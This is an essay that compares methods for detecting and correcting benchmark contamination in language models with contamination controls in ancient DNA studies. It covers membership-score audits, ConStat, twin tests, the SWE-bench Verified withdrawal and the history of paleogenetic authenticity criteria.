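A benchmark has a fixed number of items, usually hundreds or a few thousand, and repeating questions doesn't add new ones. Some benchmarks are much smaller. The 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, gave Lau and colleagues only 25 usable problems. With an e of 0.5, an audit of 25 items would be reliable only if the model had seen nearly all of them.

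Geneticists can also reuse their reference material. Present-day human DNA has almost no damage whichever laboratory sequences it, and a panel of a few hundred mitochondrial genomes can represent the possible contaminants of many specimens. But an auditor has to measure f₀ and f₁ again for each model, because membership scores depend on the model.

The calculation assumes that training on some benchmark items doesn't affect the others. The equivalent assumption holds for DNA, since a modern read in a sample doesn't change the ancient reads around it. But training on half of a benchmark may make the other half more predictable, because the questions share a format and a style. If the clean controls come from a different source, the unexposed half could then look exposed.

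Developers could supply both control groups, since they know what they trained on. Benchmark makers could help by choosing some items at random and never publishing them. An auditor could then test whether c is above zero by comparing the published items with the unpublished ones. Estimating c would still require items that the model is known to have seen.

### Closed models

Most outsiders have neither control group for a closed model, and they usually can't see its token probabilities either. In November 2026, Lau and colleagues tried to work without token probabilities by using a score based only on the model's output. They give the model the beginning of a document and check whether it predicts the next token correctly, then repeat the test with extracts from three similar documents placed before the text. The extracts often correct a wrong prediction when the document is unfamiliar to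 the model. They help less when the document was in the training data, and more often turn a right prediction into a wrong one. The score is the proportion of changed predictions that went from right to wrong.

On 11 open models with known training data, the AUROC was 0.78 for single documents and 0.95 for collections of about 100 documents, which illustrates how much weak evidence can add up. However, each collection was either part of the training data or entirely absent from it, so the result doesn't show how well the method would estimate c for a partly exposed benchmark.

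Lau and colleagues also trained models on randomly chosen collections, so that exposure did not depend on a collection's style or date. The compression-adjusted loss, the best score in the OLMo 2 test, fell to an AUROC of 0.55 for whole collections, while Min-K% rose to 0.88. Training immediately before the test favours scores that measure how well a model fits a text, so the ranking may differ for ordinary training. Still, no single score was best in every study.

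The method did not work well on commercial models. Lau and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by placing the start of each document at the beginning of the model's reply. About 93 per cent of the replies without extracts were conversational answers instead of continuations of the document, and the models produced the correct next token only about 1 per cent of the time. The scores therefore reflected the format of the replies rather than memory, and Lau and colleagues rightly don't interpret them.

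Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did continue the documents. But text they had very probably seen, such as Wikipedia articles, scored close to the clean control material from 2026. MMLU has been public for years, yet it scored no higher than the controls for any of the five models. This doesn't suggest that the models had never seen MMLU, because a strong model predicts many tokens correctly with or without the extracts, so few predictions can change and the score is based on very little data. The method is therefore likely to become less sensitive as models improve. Some companies also no longer let users write the beginning of a newer model's reply.

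## Testing the detector on samples of known composition

A low estimate of c is reassuring only if the same method gives high estimates for contaminated samples. Geneticists check this by deliberately contaminating samples.

### Mixing old and new DNA

Peyrégne and Peter took Neanderthal reads with very little contamination and added reads from present-day human DNA. They made 19 mixtures from each Neanderthal dataset, with 5 to 95 per cent added DNA in steps of five. Then they ran AuthentiCT, contDeam and the simple comparison of damage at the two ends of a read, and compared each estimate with the share of present-day DNA they had added.

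Fresh modern DNA comes in long pieces, so it would differ from Neanderthal DNA in more than its age. The researchers therefore used modern DNA that a laboratory had broken into short fragments and processed like an ancient sample.

| Method | Reads per mixture | Bias (percentage points) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthentiCT | 10,000 | +0.05 | 1.9 |
| AuthentiCT | 100,000 | +0.4 | 1.9 |
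| contDeam | 10,000 | +2.4 | 4.0 |
| contDeam | 100,000 | +1.2 | 3.2 |
| Damage at the two ends | 100,000 | −6.7 | 7.4 |

Bias is the average error, so overestimates and underestimates cancel. The root-mean-square error squares each error before averaging, so nothing cancels and large errors count for more. An auditor needs both figures. The error in the two-ended comparison is mostly a steady underestimate. If every bone behaved like these, adding about 7 points to each estimate would leave a typical error of only 3. AuthentiCT has almost no bias to remove. Its error stayed the same with ten times as many reads, so it probably comes from differences between the datasets rather than chance.

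Part of that error may come from the Neanderthal datasets, which probably contained a little modern DNA to begin with. If 2 per cent of the "ancient" reads were modern, a mixture with 5 per cent added modern DNA would be 6.9 per cent modern in total, and even a perfect program would seem to overestimate the contamination.

The mixtures also can't show what happens when the contaminant is damaged, because this one wasn't. Peyrégne and Peter simulated reads from AuthentiCT's own model of damage, so their simulations can't show whether that model is wrong. The simulations did show that the program overestimated c by 2 percentage points on average when c was below 25 per cent and only 15 per cent of exposed end bases had decayed. An estimate of 2 per cent for a lightly damaged bone is therefore compatible with no contamination.

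Renaud and colleagues tested schmutzi on simulated samples with 1 to 95 per cent contamination, then on real bones, because simulations leave out some features of real data. In one heavily contaminated Neanderthal sample, the program got nine bases wrong in one region. About 75 per cent of the DNA there was modern, compared with about half elsewhere. They suspect the cause was the molecular baits that the laboratory used to capture mitochondrial DNA. The baits had a modern human sequence, so they probably captured fewer Neanderthal fragments where Neanderthal and modern human DNA differ most.

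### Three detectors for benchmarks

The closest study for benchmarks is *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* by Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026). They ran three detectors on 25 models and compared the results with what they knew of each model's training data. The detectors were right in 201 of 335 evaluations. Unlike the DNA mixtures, each dataset was either in the training data or absent from it, so the study tests yes-or-no answers, not estimates of c.

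The first detector comes from *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024). It needs a suspect set and a reference set of similar texts that the model was not trained on. It calculates several membership scores for every text and uses half the texts to learn which weighted sum of the scores best separates the two sets. A t-test on the other half checks whether the suspect texts score higher for membership than the reference texts, and a p-value below 0.1 counts as detection. The original tests used Pythia models and the Pile (a public collection of training text). The method detected every part of the Pile and raised no false alarms.

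Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tried to do without a natural reference set. Their method trains a language model on some of the suspect texts and uses it to write new endings for the rest. The audited model can't have been trained on these endings, but they may differ from human writing. The method therefore trains two classifiers to tell real endings from synthetic ones, one using only the text and the other also using membership scores from the audited model. If the scores improve the classification, the audited model was probably trained on the real texts.

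*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) describes CoDeC, which needs no reference set. CoDeC measures how well a model predicts each item alone and then with another item from the same dataset placed before it. As in Lau and colleagues' test, the added text tends to improve the prediction less, or even worsen it, if the model has already learned the material. The CoDeC score is the percentage of items that the model predicts less well with the extra item. Zarzecki and colleagues treated scores above 80 as contaminated, below 60 as clean and anything between as undecided, and they didn't count undecided results as correct.

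| Material | LLM Dataset Inference | Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | CoDeC | Always answering "not trained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of 2,000 texts from the Pile | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| GSM8K, MMLU and DROP (OLMo 2 models) | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Medical exam questions | 18 of 28 | not run | 11 of 28 | 14 of 28 |
| Post-training data for Polish models | 47 of 66 | not run | 35 of 66 | 51 of 66 |
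| Total | 105 of 144 | 25 of 47 | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |

The last column is included because most of the correct answers were "not trained". Always giving that answer would have been right in 220 of the 335 evaluations, or 66 per cent, while the detectors were right in 60 per cent. LLM Dataset Inference, taken alone, did slightly better than always answering "not trained", but it identified only 23 of the 48 datasets that the models had trained on and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 96.

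### Why they failed

Benchmarks are often divided into a training split, which developers may train on, and a test split, which they are supposed to keep for evaluation. Zarzecki and colleagues used each split as the reference set for the other, which works only if the two contain the same kind of text.

For OLMo 2, LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged the training split of GSM8K at all three model sizes. But it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and according to Zarzecki and colleagues, OLMo 2 was not trained on either. The splits probably differ in difficulty or style. Since the method flagged every training split, its correct answers on GSM8K are weak evidence that it detected exposure. The other eight false alarms came from one set of Polish alignment data, so all 14 false alarms come from only three sources.

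The detector may have missed some cases partly because Zarzecki and colleagues used four scores, whereas the original method combines 52, and because some of the Polish and medical sets were small.

With only 2,000 texts, the generator in Post-Hoc Dataset Inference produced endings so unnatural that the text-only classifier could already detect them, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. Adding membership scores hardly helped. The method missed all 16 samples of the Pile that the models had trained on and flagged four of the 16 that they hadn't. Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each part of the Pile. The text-only AUROC fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 and the false alarms disappeared, but the method still missed nine of the 16 samples used in training. Few benchmarks have enough text to train such a generator.

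CoDeC couldn't separate splits of the same dataset. It gave every sample from the Pile a score of at least 84, whether or not the model had trained on it. This fits the original results, in which Zawalski and colleagues trained models on some MMLU questions and found that unseen MMLU questions also scored as contaminated. They consider this useful, since practice on similar questions can also inflate a benchmark score. It is less useful for checking whether the test questions leaked, because legitimate use of the training split could produce the same score. In the original tests, CoDeC separated seen from unseen data almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but the seen and unseen data mostly came from different datasets.

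A CoDeC score can also be mistaken for the share of a dataset that is contaminated. An untrained model scores about 50 on any dataset. The three OLMo 2 models were all trained on the GSM8K training split, yet they scored 86, 56 and 17, and the largest model scored lowest. It is more reasonable to use the score to look for outliers among models of similar size on the same dataset.

### The text-only check

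In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) introduced a simple way to find mismatched reference sets. They trained classifiers to separate "seen" from "unseen" texts without querying any foundation model. If such a classifier succeeds, a membership score could be succeeding for the same reason, by measuring topic or date instead of exposure.

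Simple methods that looked only at the text beat the best published detector on all eight datasets that researchers had used to test membership scores. In WikiMIA, for example, the seen texts are Wikipedia articles about events before 2017, and the unseen ones are from 2023 or later. At a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, the best detector found 43 per cent of the seen texts, a rule that only looked at the latest date in each text found 52 per cent, and a classifier based on word counts found 95 per cent. Choosing seen and unseen texts from adjacent months didn't entirely remove the differences between them. Terms such as "GPT-4" were about 25 times as likely to appear in research papers from March 2023 as in those from February.

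Maini and colleagues ran a more direct control. On WikiMIA, the Min-K% score had an AUROC of about 0.7 for Pythia. They replaced the seen articles with older Wikipedia text so that both sets were unseen, and the AUROC was still 0.7. When they compared seen and unseen Wikipedia text from the same period, the AUROC fell to about 0.5.

Shihab and colleagues made the text-only check a condition of their audit. In their earlier experiments, the seen and unseen texts came from different corpora, and the text-only AUROC was about 0.95. Their predictions of the audit's power were still accurate, so good statistical performance doesn't prove that an audit is measuring exposure. When they split one corpus at random and trained the model on half, the text-only AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54.

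A text-only AUROC close to 0.5 does not rule out a problem, because an audit adds up small differences over many items. Zhao and colleagues collected one blogger's posts, shuffled them and trained a model on some of them. They then ran LLM Dataset Inference on two sets of posts left out of training. The text-only AUROC was 0.52 to 0.59, but the method wrongly reported exposure every time, with p-values of 0.002 or less. This is probably because they took several passages from each post. Passages from the same post share a topic, but the t-test treats each as independent evidence.

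In later experiments, Shihab and colleagues accepted a text-only AUROC if the upper end of its 95 per cent interval was no higher than 0.55. That is too lenient for a large audit. If the scores in the two sets follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a gap of 0.18 standard deviations between their means. If a membership score reflected the whole gap, the difference would be four standard errors from zero with 1,000 items in each set. For a score with an efficacy of 0.5, the two-reference formula would then give a c of 36 per cent for a clean benchmark.

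The check can also miss a problem completely. In two of Shihab and colleagues' experiments with SQuAD, the text-only AUROC was 0.54 and 0.49, but the audit flagged clean sets 28 and 57 per cent of the time instead of 5. They had also measured the false-positive rate, which led them to exclude both experiments.

### What a negative finding should state

In Zarzecki and colleagues' study, LLM Dataset Inference returned "not trained" 107 times, and 25 of those results were wrong. A third of the datasets had been in the training data, so a negative result lowered the probability of exposure only from 33 to 23 per cent. Zarzecki and colleagues infer from negative results that Google's Gemma 3 models probably didn't train on the GSM8K training split. They may be right, but the method missed half the exposed datasets, so its negative results are weak evidence.

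A report of "no contamination" should therefore state:

1. **What counted as exposure.** The auditor should name the model version, the split, and the forms of exposure that the method can detect, such as exact copies or paraphrases. Later training can weaken the signals, so tests on an earlier version of the model may not apply.
2. **Where the control items came from.** This includes the text-only AUROC with its confidence interval, and evidence that the model had not seen the clean items.
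3. **How the method did on known samples.** For a yes-or-no detector, these are the detection and false-alarm rates on similar models and datasets. For an estimate of c, they are the bias and root-mean-square error on mixtures, including some with little or no contamination. An auditor can make such mixtures from the seen and unseen items of an open model.
4. **The false-positive rate on clean items.** The auditor should measure it with the same number of items as the real audit.
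5. **Whether the scores are stable.** Shihab and colleagues check that clean items score about the same in clean and contaminated models, and that the scores of seen and clean items don't shift as c changes. Otherwise training on some items may have affected the rest.
6. **The number of independent items, and the smallest share the audit could reliably detect.** Near-duplicates and repeated answers don't add to the number.

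## Deciding whether contamination changes the result, and correcting for it

How much harm contamination does depends on both c, the contaminated share, and how far the contaminated cases differ from the clean ones in whatever the study measures, so an auditor needs more than a reliable estimate of c. The same contaminated sample can therefore give a sound answer to one question and a false answer to another.

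### The Iceman's two genomes

In 1991, hikers in the Italian part of the Ötztal Alps found the frozen body of a man who had died more than 5,000 years earlier. Researchers published a genome from his hip bone in 2012. They used mitochondrial DNA to estimate contamination at 2.5 per cent or less, and expected it to have little effect on the nuclear results. In *High-coverage genome of the Tyrolean Iceman reveals unusually high Anatolian farmer ancestry* (2023), Wang, Prüfer and colleagues sequenced DNA from the same bone again and compared the two genomes.

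| | 2012 genome | 2023 genome |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of reads per position | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| Contamination, estimated from the X chromosome | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Steppe-related ancestry | 7.5% | None detected |
| Closest present-day population | Sardinians | Sardinians |

Steppe-related ancestry comes from herders who began spreading into Europe from the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas around 2900 BCE. The Iceman died earlier, between 3350 and 3120 BCE, so the earlier finding that he had this ancestry was surprising. Most present-day Europeans have it, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the finding was probably the result of modern contamination. Johannes Krause, one of the team's leaders, told Science News that the Steppe ancestry was "completely gone" (*A new look at Ötzi the Iceman's DNA reveals new ancestry*).

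The two 7.5 per cent figures match by coincidence. If half of the contaminants' ancestry was Steppe-related, 7.5 per cent contamination would add less than 4 percentage points of apparent Steppe ancestry. It would add only about 2 points if the contaminants were all women, because the estimate from the X chromosome would then overstate contamination in the rest of the nuclear genome. Errors in the ancestry estimate may account for the rest of the apparent Steppe ancestry. The best evidence against the old finding is therefore that cleaner DNA from the same bone doesn't support it.

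The same contamination did not undermine the finding about Sardinians. Wang and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the Iceman's ancestry came from early farmers. A few per cent of modern DNA can't hide a signal that large, although it can easily create a false signal of a few per cent.

### Discarding the contamination or modelling it

Some specimens are too small or too poorly preserved to sequence again, so geneticists have to work with contaminated data. One remedy is to keep only the reads that show damage, such as those with a high PMDtools score. Peyrégne and Prüfer describe how researchers used these scores to reconstruct the mitochondrial genome of a Neanderthal from Okladnikov Cave in Russia, using data with 10 per cent contamination.

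Selecting reads this way works well for mitochondrial DNA because many reads cover each position and the most common base is accepted. If 5 per cent of the selected reads are still modern, they will be in the majority at a position covered by ten reads only about three times in a million. With a single read, the chance that it is modern is one in 20. Badly preserved nuclear DNA often yields less than one read per position, so there is no majority to rely on.

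The other remedy is to keep all the reads and include the contamination in the calculation. Rearranging the two-reference formula gives the value that the clean reads would have had:

f₀ = (f − c·f₁) / (1 − c).

The formula gives a corrected Steppe share of about 4 per cent for the 2012 Iceman genome, using an observed share of 7.5 per cent, a c of 7.5 per cent and contaminants with 50 per cent Steppe ancestry. The correction would have weakened the false finding without removing it. Corrections become less precise as c rises, because the formula divides by 1 − c. At 65 per cent contamination, the highest level in the study of early Neanderthals, an error of 1 percentage point in the observed value becomes an error of almost 3 points in the corrected value.

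Sometimes a geneticist can avoid both remedies by choosing a measurement that contamination can't bias in favor of the conclusion. For the nuclear DNA from Sima de los Huesos, researchers counted reads with variants specific to Neanderthals, to Denisovans or to modern humans. Contamination adds modern human variants but very few Neanderthal ones, so the conclusion that these people were closer to Neanderthals than to Denisovans was reliable even with heavy contamination.

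### Correcting a benchmark score

The same formula applies to a benchmark:

observed score = (1 − c) × clean score + c × score on exposed items.

Suppose a model scores 75 per cent overall, c is 20 per cent, and the model gets 95 per cent of the exposed items right. The clean score is then (0.75 − 0.20 × 0.95)/0.80, or 70 per cent, so contamination has added 5 points. If the model got only 76 per cent of the exposed items right, the clean score would be 74.75 per cent, and contamination would have added a quarter of a point with the same c.

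In practice, c is uncertain. In the earlier example of a 1,000-item audit, the estimate of c was 20 per cent, with an interval of roughly 2 to 38 per cent. If the model scores 95 per cent on the exposed items, its clean score could be anywhere from 63 to 75 per cent.

The score on exposed items is also hard to measure, because an auditor who knows only c doesn't know which items those are. But it can't exceed 100 per cent, so with a c of 20 per cent the clean score is at least (0.75 − 0.20)/0.80, or 69 per cent. By the same reasoning, if a negative audit could have missed a contaminated share of up to 16 per cent, the clean score could be as low as 70 per cent. Contamination could then explain a 3-point lead over an uncontaminated rival, but not a 10-point lead.

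These calculations assume that the exposed items are about as hard as the others. They may well be easier, for instance if people mostly copy simple, memorable questions to other websites. Suppose the model would have got 85 per cent of the exposed items right without having seen them, and 70 per cent of the rest. Its score without exposure would have been 0.20 × 85 + 0.80 × 70, or 73 per cent. Contamination would then have added only 2 points, but the formula would give 5.

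Exposure to leaked items can also raise the model's score on items it never saw, for instance by teaching it a method that many questions share. If that score rose from 66 to 70 per cent, the formula returns 70 and does not account for the 4-point gain. Whether the gain counts as inflation depends on whether the model would also do better on similar problems outside the benchmark.

### An experiment on the effect of exposure

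The missing quantity is the score that the same model would have had on the same items without exposure. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, published in September, measured it directly by controlling what the models saw. The experiment used 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python, and had four steps:

1. Leave one value out of each program and offer four options. A made-up registry determines the right one, so a model can't work it out from the task.
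2. Insert each option and run the program on hidden tests. Keep the task only if one option passes every test and each of the others fails at least a quarter of them.
3. Divide the tasks into two halves. Train one copy of the model on the answers to the first half and another on the answers to the second, with each training record repeated 32 times.
4. Test both copies on every task, and subtract the score of the copy that hadn't seen the answer from the score of the copy that had.

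Each task is compared with itself, so differences in difficulty between tasks don't matter. Singh also tested two altered versions of every task, one with different wording and one with renamed data fields. The gains below are in percentage points.

| Model and language | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Gain | Gain with new wording | Gain with new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
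| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

All 12 gains were clearly above zero. Gains from exact copies varied more than threefold, so the same contaminated share can raise the total score by very different amounts. If c is 20 per cent, a gain of 10.7 points on exposed items would raise the total score by 2.1 points, and a gain of 3.2 would raise it by 0.6.

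An auditor can't use these gains to correct scores on a real benchmark. Without exposure, the models could only guess, so they scored about 25 per cent. A model that can already solve most of a benchmark has less to gain from seeing the answers. Singh also scaled down the effect of the added training by a different factor in each setting, and these factors partly determined the size of the gains. Each answer was arbitrary, so learning one could hardly help with another. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much exposure to some items raises scores on unseen ones.

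### Twin tests and ConStat

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model without the leaked items, but they can give it a twin test, which is a set of newly written questions that imitates an existing benchmark as closely as possible. For example, some models did worse on GSM1k, a 2024 twin of GSM8K, than on GSM8K itself.

A twin test set needs many questions to detect inflated scores. With 1,000 questions in each set and scores of around 70 per cent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 4 points either way, so an inflation of 5 points would be only just detectable. The twin must also be as hard as the original. If it is 3 points harder, every clean model's score on the original will appear inflated by about 3 points.

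Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, correct for the difference in difficulty by testing other models on both sets. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a reference benchmark. This can be a rephrased version of the original, a set of new questions of the same kind, or a different benchmark for the same skill.
2. Run about 20 reference models on both benchmarks. Sort the scores on each, pair those of equal rank, and fit a smooth curve through the pairs.
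3. Use the curve to predict the suspect model's score on the original from its score on the reference benchmark. The inflation is the actual score minus the prediction.
4. Repeat the calculation on random resamples of the models and questions to obtain a p-value.

In an illustration from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60 per cent on the reference benchmark. Models at that level typically score 37 per cent on the original, but this one scores 72, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. They define contamination by its effect, as a gain on the benchmark that doesn't carry over to similar tests, and their method doesn't estimate c.

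The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 models trained on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them. The training used only half of each benchmark, and the paper took the difference between a model's scores on the two halves as the true inflation. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected contamination in 60 of the 61 models. The one it missed had a true inflation of about 5 points. ConStat's estimates accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in the true values, though the difference between halves also leaves out any benefit to unseen questions.

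Rephrased questions were a worse reference than new ones. On GSM8K, the estimated inflation was on average 2.3 times as large with new questions as with rephrased ones, because the models had learned something that survived the rewording. In LeakScale, comparing Gemma's results on the original and reworded SQL tasks would reveal only 0.4 of the 10.7 points. Although Singh's rewording kept the code that identified each task, which probably made the learned answers easier to retrieve, an auditor should still prefer new questions.

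Using a different benchmark as the reference can instead overstate inflation. When MathQA was the reference for GSM8K, the small model Phi-2's score seemed inflated by 39 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that much of this came from the format, because GSM8K lets a model reason before it answers, while their MathQA test required an immediate choice. Using new GSM8K-style questions, they estimated that inflation accounted for about 8 points of Mistral 7B's GSM8K score of 39.

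ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If they have all gained 5 points from exposure, a model that has gained 8 will seem to have gained about 3. This is enough to rank models, but not to determine how good any of them is. The problem is growing for old benchmarks, since few recent models are likely to be uncontaminated.

In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) correct the model's answer to each item instead of its total score. They point out that two models can have the same accuracy while getting entirely different questions right. A correction that restores the right total may therefore still misrepresent what the model can do.

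One correction method trains several copies of the contaminated model on the same data in different orders. Confidence tends to vary more between copies for memorised answers than for easy ones. Where a model's confidence in the right answer is above a threshold, the method multiplies it by 1 − 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation between copies. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.90 and σ is 0.15, the corrected probability is 0.63. In tests on two models with 3 billion parameters, this came closer to the answers of an uncontaminated model than paraphrasing the questions or shuffling the options did. The method requires repeating the contaminated training, which most outside auditors can't do.

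### When a developer withdraws a benchmark

Sometimes the best correction is to stop using the benchmark. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software problems to fix and runs tests on each solution. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called it "increasingly contaminated" and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

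Besides contamination, the benchmark had faulty tests. OpenAI audited 27.6 per cent of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks, or at least 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. A model that solved every task properly but failed all the faulty tests would score no more than 84 per cent. The best published score had already risen from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months.

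The two faults also interact. A model trained on the original solution may reproduce details that a faulty test requires but the task description omits, so exposure could raise scores more on the broken tasks than on the sound ones. At such high scores, a further gain might come from better memory rather than better programming.

A replacement benchmark needs checking for bad questions as well as leaked ones. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken too.

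### Scoring only the clean items

A less drastic option is to drop the exposed items and score the rest. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset. Dropping exposed items corresponds to keeping only damaged reads in ancient DNA research, but it usually works less well, for two reasons.

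First, membership scores are poor filters. In the earlier example of 1,000 items, dropping every item that a typical score flagged would lower c only from 10 to 9 per cent, whereas selecting damaged reads in the illustrative bone lowered it from 30 to 1.4 per cent. A developer who can search the training data should do much better than an outsider, although such a search can also flag too many items.

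Second, the remaining items may not represent the whole benchmark. Selecting damaged reads introduces a similar bias because it favours the worst-preserved parts of a bone. In sediment with DNA of several ages, it would favour the oldest. But within one person's remains, whether a read is damaged depends little on that person's ancestry, so the selected reads should still give a roughly correct estimate of ancestry.

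With test items, the selection is often related to difficulty, which affects the score. Widely copied questions may be easier than the rest, and membership scores tend to flag predictable questions. In both cases the remaining items are harder, so the score on them is too low. The score can instead be too high if the hardest questions are discussed most online.

Older models that can't have seen the benchmark can be used to check whether the remaining items are harder than the full set. Suppose these models average 50 per cent on the full benchmark and 47 per cent on the remaining items, so those items are about 3 points harder for them. If the suspect model scores 70 per cent on the remaining items, a fairer estimate of its score on the full benchmark is about 73 per cent. The difference might not be 3 points for a much stronger model, so it is better to use several older models of different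 abilities and fit a curve, as ConStat does.

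## Having the result repeated by others

Geneticists began to insist on independent repetition after several famous results of the early 1990s turned out to be wrong. Those results relied on the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to sequence. PCR can start from a single molecule, and it copies an intact modern molecule more easily than a damaged old one. *Authenticity in Ancient DNA Studies* (Gilbert and Willerslev, 2006) shows how little contamination can cause a false result. A human cell contains between 1,000 and 10,000 copies of its mitochondrial DNA. If a PCR starts from one ancient copy, a thousandth of the mitochondrial DNA in a single modern cell can make up half of the starting material.

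### Leaves, amber and a dinosaur

In 1990, Edward Golenberg's team reported a gene sequence about 800 bases long from a magnolia leaf that had lain in lake sediment at Clarkia, Idaho, for 17 to 20 million years. Two years later, another team appeared to confirm the result by reporting the same gene from a bald cypress at the same site. But Svante Pääbo and Allan Wilson argued that DNA in wet sediment should have broken down long before. With Arend Sidow, they extracted DNA from other Clarkia fossils and found long fragments that came from bacteria.

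Amber seemed more promising because it seals an insect off from water. Researchers reported DNA from a termite in Dominican amber in 1992, and in 1993 Raúl Cano's team reported DNA from a Lebanese weevil at least 120 million years old. In 1997, Jeremy Austin and his colleagues at the Natural History Museum in London tried to extract DNA from bees and flies in amber and in copal, a younger resin. They found no insect DNA that they could accept as ancient.

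The dinosaur claim came from Scott Woodward's team, who in 1994 reported part of a mitochondrial gene from bone fragments found in a Utah coal mine. The sequence matched no known animal, as one might expect of a dinosaur's. In 1995, Hans Zischler and colleagues showed that it was human. Pieces of mitochondrial DNA sometimes get copied into the nucleus, where they mutate separately for millions of years. These copies no longer match human mitochondrial DNA, so anyone who compares them only with mitochondrial sequences could mistake them for DNA from an unknown species. Woodward's team had compared their sequence with the wrong reference group, and they wouldn't have discovered this by repeating the PCR.

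*Methodological Changes in the Field of Paleogenetics* (Danielewski, Żuraszek and colleagues, 2023) describes how scientists rejected many findings of this period, some because they came from contamination and others because nobody could repeat them. Scientists have even doubted Pääbo's early sequence from an Egyptian mummy, which was suspiciously long for ancient DNA and was never replicated by another laboratory.

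### The nine criteria

In 2000, Alan Cooper and Hendrik Poinar published the best-known list of precautions. In outline, they wanted researchers to:

1. work in a laboratory that is physically separate from any work on modern DNA;
2. run blank samples through the extraction and the PCR;
3. check that short sequences copy more readily than long ones, as they should if the DNA is broken;
4. get the same result from more than one extract of the specimen;
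5. sequence many individual copies from each PCR, to see whether they contain a mixture;
6. have a second laboratory extract and sequence a separate sample of the specimen;
7. test whether other molecules, such as proteins, have survived;
8. measure how many DNA molecules the PCR started from;
9. look for DNA in animal remains from the same site.

The list made careless work harder to publish, but Gilbert and Willerslev point out that most such precautions guard against DNA that enters in the laboratory, whereas much contamination is already inside the bone. Air spaces make up about 8 per cent of the volume of fresh bone and can exceed 40 per cent in degraded bone, so sweat or washing water can soak in well below the surface that researchers clean.

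A second laboratory can repeat a result that comes from contamination. Suppose an excavator handled a bone with no DNA of its own, and nobody else left much DNA on it. The blanks will be clean, and two extracts and the second laboratory will all give the same result. The copies from each PCR will all have the same sequence, since there is only one contaminant. The modern DNA may even have broken down enough that short pieces copy best. Gilbert and Willerslev warn that this study could gain "a seal of authenticity" by following the guidelines.

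They also object that a rigid list of criteria can block good work, since a study may be sound without meeting all of them. They would rather readers ask four questions of each case: whether DNA is likely to have survived, whether the researchers could tell it from contamination, whether they copied it accurately, and whether they had enough of it to support the conclusion. This takes more judgement than following a checklist, and judgements can be wrong. Gilbert and Willerslev themselves thought DNA unlikely to last more than a million years, even in permafrost. Anyone who treated that as a limit would have rejected the DNA that, according to Danielewski and colleagues, researchers had recovered by 2022 from two-million-year-old sediments in Greenland.

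Cooper (2004) took a fairly modest view of the criteria, accepting that even with strict precautions, it can be impossible to tell whether modern-looking human DNA is authentic. This is partly because fragments of old and new DNA can join during PCR and produce an artificial sequence that looks real.

The same objections apply to a checklist for AI audits. An auditor could describe the control items, false-positive rate and sample size perfectly and still miss a benchmark that leaked in translated form. A developer could find that leak by searching the training data directly, even if the search met fewer than half of the checklist's requirements.

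### Human DNA in cave bear teeth

An experiment with cave bears showed that a second extract can prove little. In *No Evidence of Neandertal mtDNA Contribution to Early Modern Humans*, Serre, Langaney and colleagues (2004) tested whether early modern humans in Europe had inherited mitochondrial DNA from Neanderthals. Alongside their human fossils, they processed six cave bear teeth from Croatia and Austria, using a PCR that copies human, Neanderthal and ape DNA.

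All six teeth yielded human DNA, and two independent extracts from one tooth gave the same human sequence. If that tooth had been human, the result would have met the fourth criterion. Serre and colleagues therefore call agreement between two extracts "a necessary, but not sufficient, criterion of authenticity" for human remains.

The requirement that a result be repeated needs a qualification when DNA is scarce, because some extracts will contain none of it by chance. Serre and colleagues made three extracts from most of their fossils for this reason. If each extract has a 60 per cent chance of containing the specimen's DNA, two extracts will both contain it only 36 per cent of the time, whereas at least two of three will contain it about 65 per cent of the time.

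The cave bears were useful because any human DNA in them had to be contamination. For the human fossils, Serre and colleagues tested only for Neanderthal-type mitochondrial DNA, so that a contaminant couldn't produce a false positive. They used a second PCR that copies only this type, even when modern DNA greatly outnumbers it.

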